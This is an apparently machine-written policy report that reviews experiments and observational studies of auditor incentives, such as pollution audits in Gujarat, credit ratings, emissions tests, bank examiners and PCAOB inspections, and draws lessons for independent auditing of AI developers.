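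These results are compatible because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them remained over the limit. They acted because they faced the harshest penalties. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

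Accurate private audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because they went to a government agency that could punish the plants, including by cutting off their electricity. An AI developer whose auditor reports a serious problem under a voluntary accord may face bad publicity, but the accord gives no one similar power to punish it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly through cleaner air and water. They warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and they note that the results might weaken over time if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

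### Doubling government inspections

In the same years, the group tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. The sample of 961 plants was larger and included many that didn't need a private audit. The project hired recently retired regulatory staff to make extra visits to a random half of the plants.

In preliminary results that Duflo and colleagues reported to their funder, the selected plants received 3.1 inspections a year and the others 1.4. Over the experiment, the regulator issued 0.35 citations per selected plant and 0.15 per comparison plant, and sent the selected plants nearly twice as many closure warnings. But it closed or disconnected hardly any more of them, and the fall in pollution, about 0.1 standard deviations, was too small to distinguish from zero. The final version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), reports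 that plants increased their compliance only slightly.

The program greatly increased inspections and also raised citations, but it hardly improved the detection of the violations that mattered most. In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator became no better at finding extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the limit. Judging the program only by its inspections and citations would therefore have overstated its success.

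Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits failed because the experiment required inspectors to make them at random. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year but may visit those it expects to be the dirtiest ten times a year. The researchers modeled how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator led plants to cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this is weaker evidence than the experiment itself.

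Targeting can help inspectors find many more of the worst polluters. Suppose 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and inspectors can visit 20. If they choose at random, they will find one extreme polluter on average. If they choose using complaints and past records, they might find four. This advantage depends on good information, and the researchers found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor. They estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

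An agency that checks AI developers has few companies to choose from, but it must still choose which models, claims and documents to examine. The Gujarat results suggest that a legal quota, such as four inspections per developer per year, could use up staff time that experienced inspectors would have spent on claims they already doubted. But officials who are free to choose could also avoid examining a company they have grown close to, and some random checks would limit that risk.

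The estimated effect of the private audit reform on pollution was about twice that of the extra inspections. But the researchers gave the private auditors new reasons to be honest, while for the government they mostly just increased the number of inspections. They didn't try backchecking the inspectors or paying them for accuracy, so the result doesn't show that private auditors are better than government inspectors.

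### Government audits of Indonesian roads

Government audits had a clearer effect in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, he raised the probability of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent. He measured missing spending as the difference between what each village claimed to have spent and what independent engineers estimated the road should have cost. This difference includes theft, but some of it could reflect errors in the estimates.

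Audits of village road projects in Indonesia reduced the share of spending that went missing from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized experiments. Villages used more materials in their roads, and the prices in their accounts did not change. The builders knew from the start that they would be audited, so they could decide to steal less before any auditor arrived.

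The auditors came from a government agency that many people considered corrupt, so the result is evidence that a government auditor with a poor reputation can still be useful. It doesn't show how a private firm or a nonprofit would have done in the same villages. About a fifth of the spending was still missing even though every project team expected an audit.

Olken also tested monitoring by the villagers themselves. Some villages received extra invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villagers also received anonymous comment forms. On average, neither had much effect on missing spending. Olken found that participation reduced the wages that went missing but not the materials, which made up three-quarters of the cost. He suggests a free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits when someone checks the materials, so each person leaves the work to others.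 But a worker who doesn't get paid has a personal reason to complain. J-PAL notes that the comment forms did help when schools distributed them, because village officials could not then control who received one.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalyzed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and offered a different explanation. They found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in audited villages. They argue that villagers make less effort when they believe a capable auditor is already checking. If so, the two kinds of monitoring partly replace each other. Outside researchers and users now find many faults in AI models, and some of these faults could go unnoticed if an official audit persuaded those people to stop looking.

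Olken's audits probably worked better than the extra inspections in Gujarat partly because his villages went from almost no chance of an audit to certainty, while the Gujarat plants already received more than one inspection a year. Officials in Indonesia could also respond by stealing less, which required no spending, whereas a factory has to run or install equipment. These are guesses from comparing two countries, because neither experiment varied these conditions.

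### Laboratory experiments on who hires the auditor

The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, but in a laboratory, researchers can change who hires the auditor and nothing else. They set up a small market in which participants play managers, investors or auditors, and pay them according to how well they do. The researchers know what each auditor saw, so they can tell a failure to find a problem from a failure to report it, which outsiders can rarely do in real audits.

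Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, let managers hire and fire auditors in some markets and investors do so in others. Auditors violated their independence significantly less often when investors had this power. Fewer violations also increased the total gains from trade. This supports DeAngelo's argument that auditors become less honest when the party they report on can dismiss them.

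Laboratory markets leave out much of what makes real auditing difficult. Participants usually play for small sums, and no auditor stands to lose a career or gain a job with a client. The auditor can normally learn the truth by paying a fee the researchers set, whereas someone auditing an AI model may spend weeks on it and still be unsure what they found. The experiments therefore provide evidence about auditors' willingness to report what they find, but little about their skill in finding it.

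Investors may also be poor substitutes for the public on AI safety. Investors in Mayhew and Pike's markets wanted accurate reports. An AI developer's shareholders want to know about problems that could reduce the value of their shares, but they might prefer an auditor who stayed quiet about a danger to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for. Letting investors choose the auditor would therefore protect outsiders less than it protects investors.

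### None of the experiments changed the auditor's owner

None of the experiments described here assigned some companies to a private auditor and others to a nonprofit or a government agency. In the Gujarat audit experiment, private firms audited all of the plants. The people who did the extra inspections and Olken's audits worked for the government or had recently retired from it. In the laboratory, participants played the role of auditor.

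In the Gujarat audit scheme, the engineering colleges that did the backchecks also audited the state's largest plants. Most of these colleges were nonprofits. In their report to the funder, Duflo and colleagues speculate that the colleges cared more about their reputation and had less reason to distort results to win business. They had no data on how accurate the colleges' own audits were. The experiment treats the colleges' readings as the truth, so it can't show whether nonprofits are more honest than firms.

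In the experiment, the same private firms, with the same owners and staff, gave very different reports when their incentives changed. Ownership alone therefore can't explain the false reports. Ownership might still affect how large a reform needs to be, or whether an auditor behaves well when nobody is checking.

### Remeasuring claims about AI

All of these experiments relied on checking the auditor against something close to the truth. In Gujarat, an engineering college could return to the same pipe or chimney, measure the same pollutant by the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. These backchecks cost about $180 per plant per year. In Indonesia, an engineer could estimate how much rock and sand a finished road contained.

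Some claims about AI can be rechecked in a similar way. If a developer claims that its model refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests in a fixed set, a second tester can send the same requests to the same model and count the refusals. Somebody has to save a copy of the model and its settings on the day of the audit, because the developer may change the product before the second test. A second checker can also review the access logs to see who copied a model's weights.

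Other claims can't be checked against anything like a legal limit or a pollution meter. Suppose an auditor concludes that a developer's training doesn't reward a model for deceiving the people who oversee it. A second auditor might need weeks to go through the same training records. No measurement would settle a disagreement between the two, and even if they agreed, both might have missed the same thing. It is also hard to confirm that a model can't do something dangerous, because a tester who fails to make it do so may not have found the right method.

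This makes Gujarat's pay system harder to copy. Auditors there earned more when their results matched the backchecks, and the easiest way to match them was to measure carefully. If the auditor and the backchecker both rely on judgment, the auditor could earn the bonus by predicting the backchecker's opinion. Paying for accuracy therefore makes sense for claims that someone can remeasure, but it could encourage conformity on other claims. Random assignment would still protect auditors from dismissal, but it would not stop those on a fixed fee from skimping.

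There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. The 473 plants in the Gujarat experiment were too few to separate the effects of the reform's parts, so an experiment on the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 would be far too small to do so. Researchers could instead assign auditors at random to individual claims or model releases. This would give them more cases, although results from the same company would not be fully independent.

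Another way to test an auditor is to plant a problem and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues illustrate this idea, which comes from the economist Rahman, with a shop owner who secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. They thought it impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to encourage some factories to pollute more. It would be safer with AI, because a developer could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model that no customer uses. If the auditor didn't know which copy had the flaw, or that there was a test, the test would measure both whether the auditor finds flaws and whether it reports them. But flaws that people know how to plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. The developer would also probably have to help plant the flaw, and could then warn the auditor.

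## Observational studies of for-profit auditors

The Gujarat reform simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked them. In commercial markets, sometimes only one of these changes. Researchers have used such changes, and differences between local markets, to study credit-rating agencies, vehicle testing stations and firms that inspect factories for foreign buyers. Nobody assigned auditors at random in these studies, so every result has at least one alternative explanation.

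### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. During those four years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

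Before S&P's change, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards the two agencies' ratings no longer differed, because S&P's had risen by about 20 percent of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise cut a borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P also raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, namely on bonds likely to bring higher fees and on bonds of weaker borrowers, who had more to gain from a better rating.

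But the higher ratings may also have been more accurate. A company that hires an agency may tell it things that outsiders don't know, including good news. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic than investor-paid ones, the companies they rated went on to earn higher profits. The issuer-paid agencies also became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier. Bonsall therefore interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information.

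Both explanations could be partly right, since payment by the issuer may help an agency find out more and also make it less willing to publish bad news. The increase was concentrated among weaker borrowers, which supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation, although private information may also matter most for those companies. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator can likewise show it unreleased models and internal records. If somebody else pays, a law or contract may have to guarantee that access.

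Investors can also want an inflated rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some institutions hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an inflated rating lets these institutions buy higher-yield bonds without holding the extra capital. Investors in Mayhew and Pike's laboratory markets chose more independent auditors, but they had no such reason to want a false report.

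### Competition between rating agencies

Moody's and S&P dominated American credit ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to measure competition. The study examined how Moody's and S&P rated borrowers in 24 industries from 1995 to 2006, using about 20,000 company ratings and 369,000 bond ratings.

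Where Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, company ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average. This is equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was weakly significant. For individual bonds, the effect was about one bond in 17.

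These increases are small, but ratings also became worse at separating risky companies from safe ones. In one calculation, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition gave Moody's and S&P less reason to protect their reputations, because it reduced the future profits they could expect from a good one. In DeAngelo's terms, those expected profits are the agencies' collateral bond. Shopping by issuers for the best rating can't explain the result, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay for a rating.

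The main rival explanation is that Fitch expanded in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no significant relationship between Fitch's growth in an industry and that industry's borrowing or profits. They also found that accounting figures predicted defaults no worse where Fitch had a large market share, so defaults had not become harder to predict in general. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relationship between Fitch's share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore weaker than the large difference in default prediction suggests.

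The effect of competition may also depend on which agency gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. More pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition seems to help in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that stock analysts became more accurate when they faced more competition. The investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right. AI auditing looks more like bond rating than stock analysis, both in who pays and in how long it can take to discover a mistake. Under the White House accord, AI developers hire their own auditors. A bond may not come due for 10 or 20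 years, and years could also pass before anyone discovers that an AI auditor missed a dangerous flaw.

### Vehicle emissions tests

California requires most drivers to have their cars' emissions tested every two years, and private garages, service stations and dealers do the testing. Drivers want their cars to pass and can go elsewhere next time if they fail. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, asked whether this leads inspectors to help cars pass.

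State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside. The results had no consequences for the drivers, so the officials had no customers to please. Hubbard compared these results with those of private inspections, allowing for differences between the cars. His later paper, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001), reports that about 20 percent of cars failed private inspections, compared with about 40 percent in the roadside tests. If the roadside tests were right, private inspectors revealed about half of all failures. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants revealed roughly 35 percent of violations.

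Repairs made shortly before the official test could innocently explain some of that gap. But private inspectors didn't help every kind of car to pass. Newer cars tested at dealerships were no less likely to fail than at the roadside. A warranty would cover their repairs, so the owners had much less to lose from a failed test and the dealers had no need to protect them from a repair bill.

Leniency was profitable because drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Hubbard estimates that failing one more car a month would eventually cost an average firm about $47 a month in inspection profits.

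The same incentive should grow stronger when a driver has more stations to choose from. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues tested this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million inspections at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars and then earn far more from years of servicing and repairs than from the test.

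Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage. About 7 percent of cars fail, so with one more rival nearby, about 9 of the 700 cars in every 10,000 that normally fail would pass. Each rival has a small effect, but some stations had more than ten.

Pass rates may be higher where stations cluster because people there look after their cars better, or because stations learn ways of cheating from their neighbors. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 fleet stations, which tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police force, university or utility. These stations had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. They were also about 4 percentage points less likely than ordinary stations to pass a comparable vehicle,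 though this may be because police cars and utility vans get harder use. Among ordinary stations, competition raised the pass rate more for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain by better maintenance.

California has since tried to make strictness profitable. Under its STAR program, set up in 2013, the state sends most older cars, and newer ones that seem likely to fail, to stations that meet performance standards. One standard is based on whether the cars a station certified pass their next inspection more often than expected. A station that passes cars that should fail can therefore lose business two years later.

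According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026), STAR stations did 83 percent of all tests in 2025. Cars from high-scoring stations failed less often at the roadside than cars from low-scoring ones. The overall roadside failure rate fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2025, while the failure rate at the stations hardly changed.

STAR may not be the only cause of this improvement. Drivers volunteer for roadside tests, and careful owners may choose better stations. The state also revoked more than 1,300 licenses from 2016 to 2025, in cases that began with suspicious patterns in the test data. And the program hasn't solved the problem. Among 25-year-old cars, 34 percent failed at the roadside but only 15 percent at the stations, although the Bureau of Automotive Repair warns that the two tests aren't fully comparable.

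A public body could score AI auditors in a similar way, by recording how often serious problems turn up later in systems they passed. California can do this because an average station tests 1,500 cars a year. An AI auditor might assess two or three developers, so a single missed flaw would be weak evidence of how carefully it usually works.

### Factory audits

Many multinational companies have codes of conduct on working conditions and send private auditors to check whether their suppliers follow them. The company pays for some of these audits and the supplier pays for others. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world.

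In a summary of the study, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) report that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had less experience or training, was all male, or had visited that supplier before.

The result on payment matches the direction of the change at S&P, but suppliers who pay for their own audits may run better factories. A returning team may also find fewer violations because the supplier fixed the earlier ones. If familiarity explains the drop instead, the finding supports Chiodo's worry that auditors who make friends at a company find it harder to criticize that company. The researchers had no backchecks of the audits, so they had to treat more reported violations as a sign of a stricter audit.

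The findings on training and experience concern auditors' skill rather than their incentives. An inexperienced auditor may miss a blocked fire exit or a false timesheet even with no wish to please anybody, and changing who pays wouldn't supply the missing skill. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier account of the project, describes the strictest auditors as experienced and highly trained.

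### Large accounting firms

DeAngelo predicted that large audit firms would do better work because they have more to lose. Companies that hire the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do tend to publish more reliable accounts. But these clients are often large and well run, so their accounts might be reliable with any auditor.

Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang tested this explanation in 2011 by matching clients of the largest audit firms with similar companies that used smaller auditors. The differences in audit quality largely disappeared. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang replied in 2017 that this result depended on how the matching was done. They tried many random combinations of reasonable matching choices, and most still showed an advantage for the largest firms on most measures of quality. An auditor's size probably makes some difference, but less than a simple comparison of clients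 suggests.

Researchers also disagree about why large audit firms would be more careful. One reason could be fear of lawsuits. Khurana and Raman found in 2004 that investors accepted a lower return on shares in companies audited by one of the largest firms in the United States, but not in Australia, Canada or Britain, where lawsuits against auditors were less of a threat. If reputation alone made these firms trustworthy, investors should have accepted a lower return in all four countries. It is uncertain how much of a threat lawsuits would be to AI auditors, because it is unclear who could sue over a clean report that turned out to be wrong.

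A German accounting scandal is evidence that an auditor's reputation matters to its clients. ComROAD, a technology company that KPMG audited, turned out to have invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang reported in 2008 that shares in KPMG's other German clients lost about 3 percent of their value around the revelations, and that more of those clients than usual changed auditors. Auditors in Germany faced little risk of lawsuits, so the clients seem to have been reacting to the damage to KPMG's reputation.

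Rating agencies also care about their reputations. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was still small in many industries. Investors paid attention to ratings long before regulators relied on them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) studies the first ratings, which John Moody published in a 1909 book about railroad bonds. When he rated a bond lower than its price implied, its yield rose, although public information could explain most of his ratings.

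Studies of specialist auditors face the same problem of client selection. Balsam, Krishnan and Yang found in 2003 that companies reported more reliable earnings when their auditor specialized in their industry. Ten years later, Minutti-Meza compared similar clients of specialist and non-specialist auditors and found no clear difference. All the auditors in both studies already knew accounting, so the results don't show that an accountant with no technical training could audit a frontier AI developer.

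### Rotation and consulting fees

Regulators often make audit firms replace the partner in charge of a client after several years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used data from China on how often auditors made companies correct their accounts before publishing them. They reported that corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner probably looked harder because a successor would soon review the same files.

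Changing the whole firm may be riskier. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were more likely to have given no warning if they were in their first few years with the client. This could be because new auditors know less about the client, though new clients may also be more troubled than old ones. For AI, replacing the lead evaluator while keeping most of the team would preserve more knowledge than hiring a new organization every few years.

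An auditor that also sells advice to a client has more income to lose by criticizing that client. Two American studies from 2002 reached different results on whether this affects audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that bought more advice from their auditor were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulated accounts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between fees for advice and an auditor's willingness to warn that a company might fail. Companies that buy a lot of advice may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, and an auditor may give way on small matters but still warn that a client might fail.

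The evidence on rating agencies is more worrying. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* used Indian records of what issuers paid agencies for services other than ratings. Agencies that sold a company these services rated it higher than other agencies did, and the difference grew with the amount paid. These companies also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the agencies' private information is unlikely to explain the higher ratings. An AI evaluator that sells a developer monitoring software or safety advice would have a similar conflict of interest, even if it charged nothing for the audit.

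### Differences among for-profit auditors

For-profit auditors in the same market can behave very differently. In California, cars were much more likely to fail inspection at chain stores such as Sears and Pep Boys than at independent garages, and more likely to fail at firms with many inspectors. Hubbard attributes this to each inspector's incentives. If failing a car loses a regular customer, the inspector bears more of the loss in a two-person garage than in a large firm, where most of it falls on other people.

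In New York, stations in their first year were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition. They had few regular customers and might not survive long enough to benefit from a reputation for honesty. Many AI auditing firms are also new, and some may be under similar pressure to win their first large client.

An inspector's employer seems to affect pass rates more than the individual inspector does. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new station. Checking an AI auditor's qualifications would therefore miss much of what determines its behavior, including how managers treat employees whose findings upset a client.

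Shareholders can also influence an auditor. Some Moody's employees told Congress that managers put more emphasis on revenue and market share after Moody's became a separate public company in 2000. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 percent of its shares from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to bonds of companies in which these two investors held large stakes. The gap was wider when the stake was larger or the investors had held it for longer. The study found no sign that Moody's knew more about these companies.

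Moody's and S&P were both for-profit, and the difference between them came from who their shareholders were and what else those shareholders owned. The car dealers Hubbard studied were also for-profit, yet they failed as many of the newer cars as state officials did. An AI auditor would count as for-profit whether it belonged to its own staff or to a fund with a large stake in one of the developers it audits.

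## Observational studies of government inspectors and of public oversight of auditors

Governments can inspect companies themselves, or leave that to private auditors and inspect the auditors. In American banking, federal and state supervisors take turns inspecting the same banks, so researchers can compare two public inspectors doing the same work. In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the private firms that audit listed companies.

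### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banks can choose who supervises them, so simply comparing agencies would be misleading. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, changed its legal form in 2007 and moved to a new federal supervisor after its existing supervisors became critical of its lending.

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting most state-licensed banks, with 12 or 18 months between inspections. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings each bank received from state and federal examiners. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive in a bad year. If a bank regularly gets worse ratings from one agency, the agency is the likely reason.

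Examiners rate a bank from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern), based on its capital, loans, management and three other factors. The federal examiners came from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits. In a 2013 version of the paper, covering 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues report who changed the ratings:

| | Federal examiners | State examiners |
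|---|---|---|
| Share of all downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Share of downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Share of all upgrades | 45% | 55% |

A switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of a standard deviation. On average, the next state examination reversed most of that change. The two kinds of examiner disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, where they had the most discretion. An auditor deciding whether an AI developer's safety committee controls anything would need to make a similar judgment.

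State supervisors disputed the findings in comments that their professional association sent on an early draft (CSBS, 2012). Two of the four researchers worked for regional Federal Reserve banks at the time, which is a reason for caution, although the ratings came from official records and both federal agencies were stricter than the states. The study also covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and most of them were small.

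### What happened to the banks

During periods of federal supervision, banks held more capital, reported more overdue loans and earned less. These effects were small, at 3 to 5 percent of a standard deviation for each extra quarter of federal supervision, and lending grew no more slowly. Some banks began to adjust their books in the six months before federal examiners were due. An AI developer that knows when its auditor is coming could prepare in the same way.

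These results don't show whether the federal examiners were too strict or the state ones too lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found several signs that leniency was harmful. Banks failed more often in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to get into severe financial trouble later. The researchers acknowledge that some bank failures are a normal result of taking risks and that they can't show leniency caused the trouble.

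Before the rotation began, both agencies examined these state-licensed banks in every cycle. The study compared the banks with similar ones whose supervision hadn't changed. After the agencies started taking turns, the state-licensed banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. The change reduced paperwork, but the banks saw the stricter examiner only half as often.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

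The local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50 percent wider. State officials were most lenient when unemployment was high and banks were most likely to need correction. They may have worried that a bad rating would force a bank to close or merge, and that the state would lose jobs and loans.

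A national agency could face similar pressure over AI. If the government sees a developer as important to the economy or to competition with other countries, the agency would be in a position similar to that of a state supervisor overseeing a large local bank. The agency could then be most reluctant to criticize the developer when it was struggling to keep up with foreign rivals.

Examiners' skill mattered too. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave banks ratings closer to those of the federal agencies. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget made no clear difference. A government that wants to audit AI developers may therefore gain little by quickly hiring many inexperienced inspectors. Slow hiring could still do harm if it leaves an agency without its few specialists for months. Agarwal and colleagues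 didn't measure how long it took to fill jobs.

One study used online résumés to estimate how many bank examiners in each state later moved to jobs in finance, and found that more had moved in the stricter states. This is the opposite of what the common worry about the revolving door predicts, which is that public inspectors go easy on companies where they hope to work. The researchers think banks hired the most capable examiners, who had also been better at finding problems. An examiner who wants a job in the industry may have reason to look competent as well as to be friendly. But because the study compared states, it can't rule out favors by individual examiners.

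State agencies also charge the banks they supervise, and larger banks pay more, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation receive no payment for their examinations. The gap in ratings was about 30 percent wider for banks one standard deviation larger. Fees could explain this, but larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change supervisors. A government inspector can depend on a client's money too, and an agency that could charge only a few AI developers would depend heavily on each.

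### Random audits in Brazil

Between 2003 and 2015, Brazil's federal audit agency chose by lottery which municipalities to audit for misuse of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action 20 percent more likely. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

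Avis and colleagues used a model of how politicians weigh risks to estimate that most of the reduction came from fear of penalties other than losing an election. The threat of punishment also made the factory audits in Gujarat effective.

The 8 percent reduction in Brazil is small compared with the effect in Indonesia, where the certainty of an audit cut missing spending by almost a third. But the Brazilian estimate compares audited local governments with ones that had never been audited, and those knew they might be next. It leaves out any corruption that the lottery prevented in both groups, so the program as a whole may have reduced corruption by more.

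### Comparing public and private inspectors

No well-known study has randomly assigned public and private inspectors to the same task. In Hubbard's study of emissions tests in California, which comes fairly close, private inspectors with little to gain from leniency were as strict as state officials.

Leniency therefore seems to depend on what an inspector stands to lose. State bank supervisors had no shareholders, but they were more lenient when a strict rating could have hurt the local economy.

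### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Brundage and colleagues use it as the model for the "auditor of auditors" they recommend for AI. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the board tries to deter audit firms from careless work by making it more likely to be discovered.

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, describes much of the process in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). An inspection has five main steps:

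1. The board decides when to inspect. It visits firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others once every three years.
2. Inspectors choose which audits to examine. They select most of them because they look risky and a few at random.
3. They read the auditor's files and look at the whole firm, including how it accepts clients and pays partners. Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now* describes these as separate tracks.
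4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it. Once the board has approved a final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, to review it.
5. The board publishes its findings on individual audits. It keeps criticisms of the firm's internal quality control secret unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. In September 2026, the PCAOB published further parts of two earlier reports for this reason.

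Audit firms don't choose their inspectors, who work for the PCAOB. A fee on listed companies and brokers pays for the board, according to NYSSCPA's *SEC Cuts PCAOB Funding by 9.4%*. But the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so the board depends on whoever runs the SEC.

### Whether inspections improve audits

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years several governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

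Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce their own laws. But an audit firm doesn't decide whether its government lets inspectors in, so the results are less likely to reflect careful firms volunteering for inspection. Inspectors read only a small share of an auditor's files, so the results also suggest that the possibility of inspection can change an auditor's behavior.

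Large American companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors in their accounts. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in 2017 that when inspectors found more faults in an accounting firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more negative opinions. More of these opinions went to companies whose accounts did contain errors, so the auditors weren't just criticizing more clients to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors did more work.

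Both studies support the idea that a public body can improve private audits without choosing the auditors. But the inspected firms already knew how to audit accounts and had detailed standards to follow. An inspector of AI auditors would have to judge work for which no agreed standard exists.

### What the deficiency rate measures

The usual measure of an audit firm's performance is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms by year of inspection:

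| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

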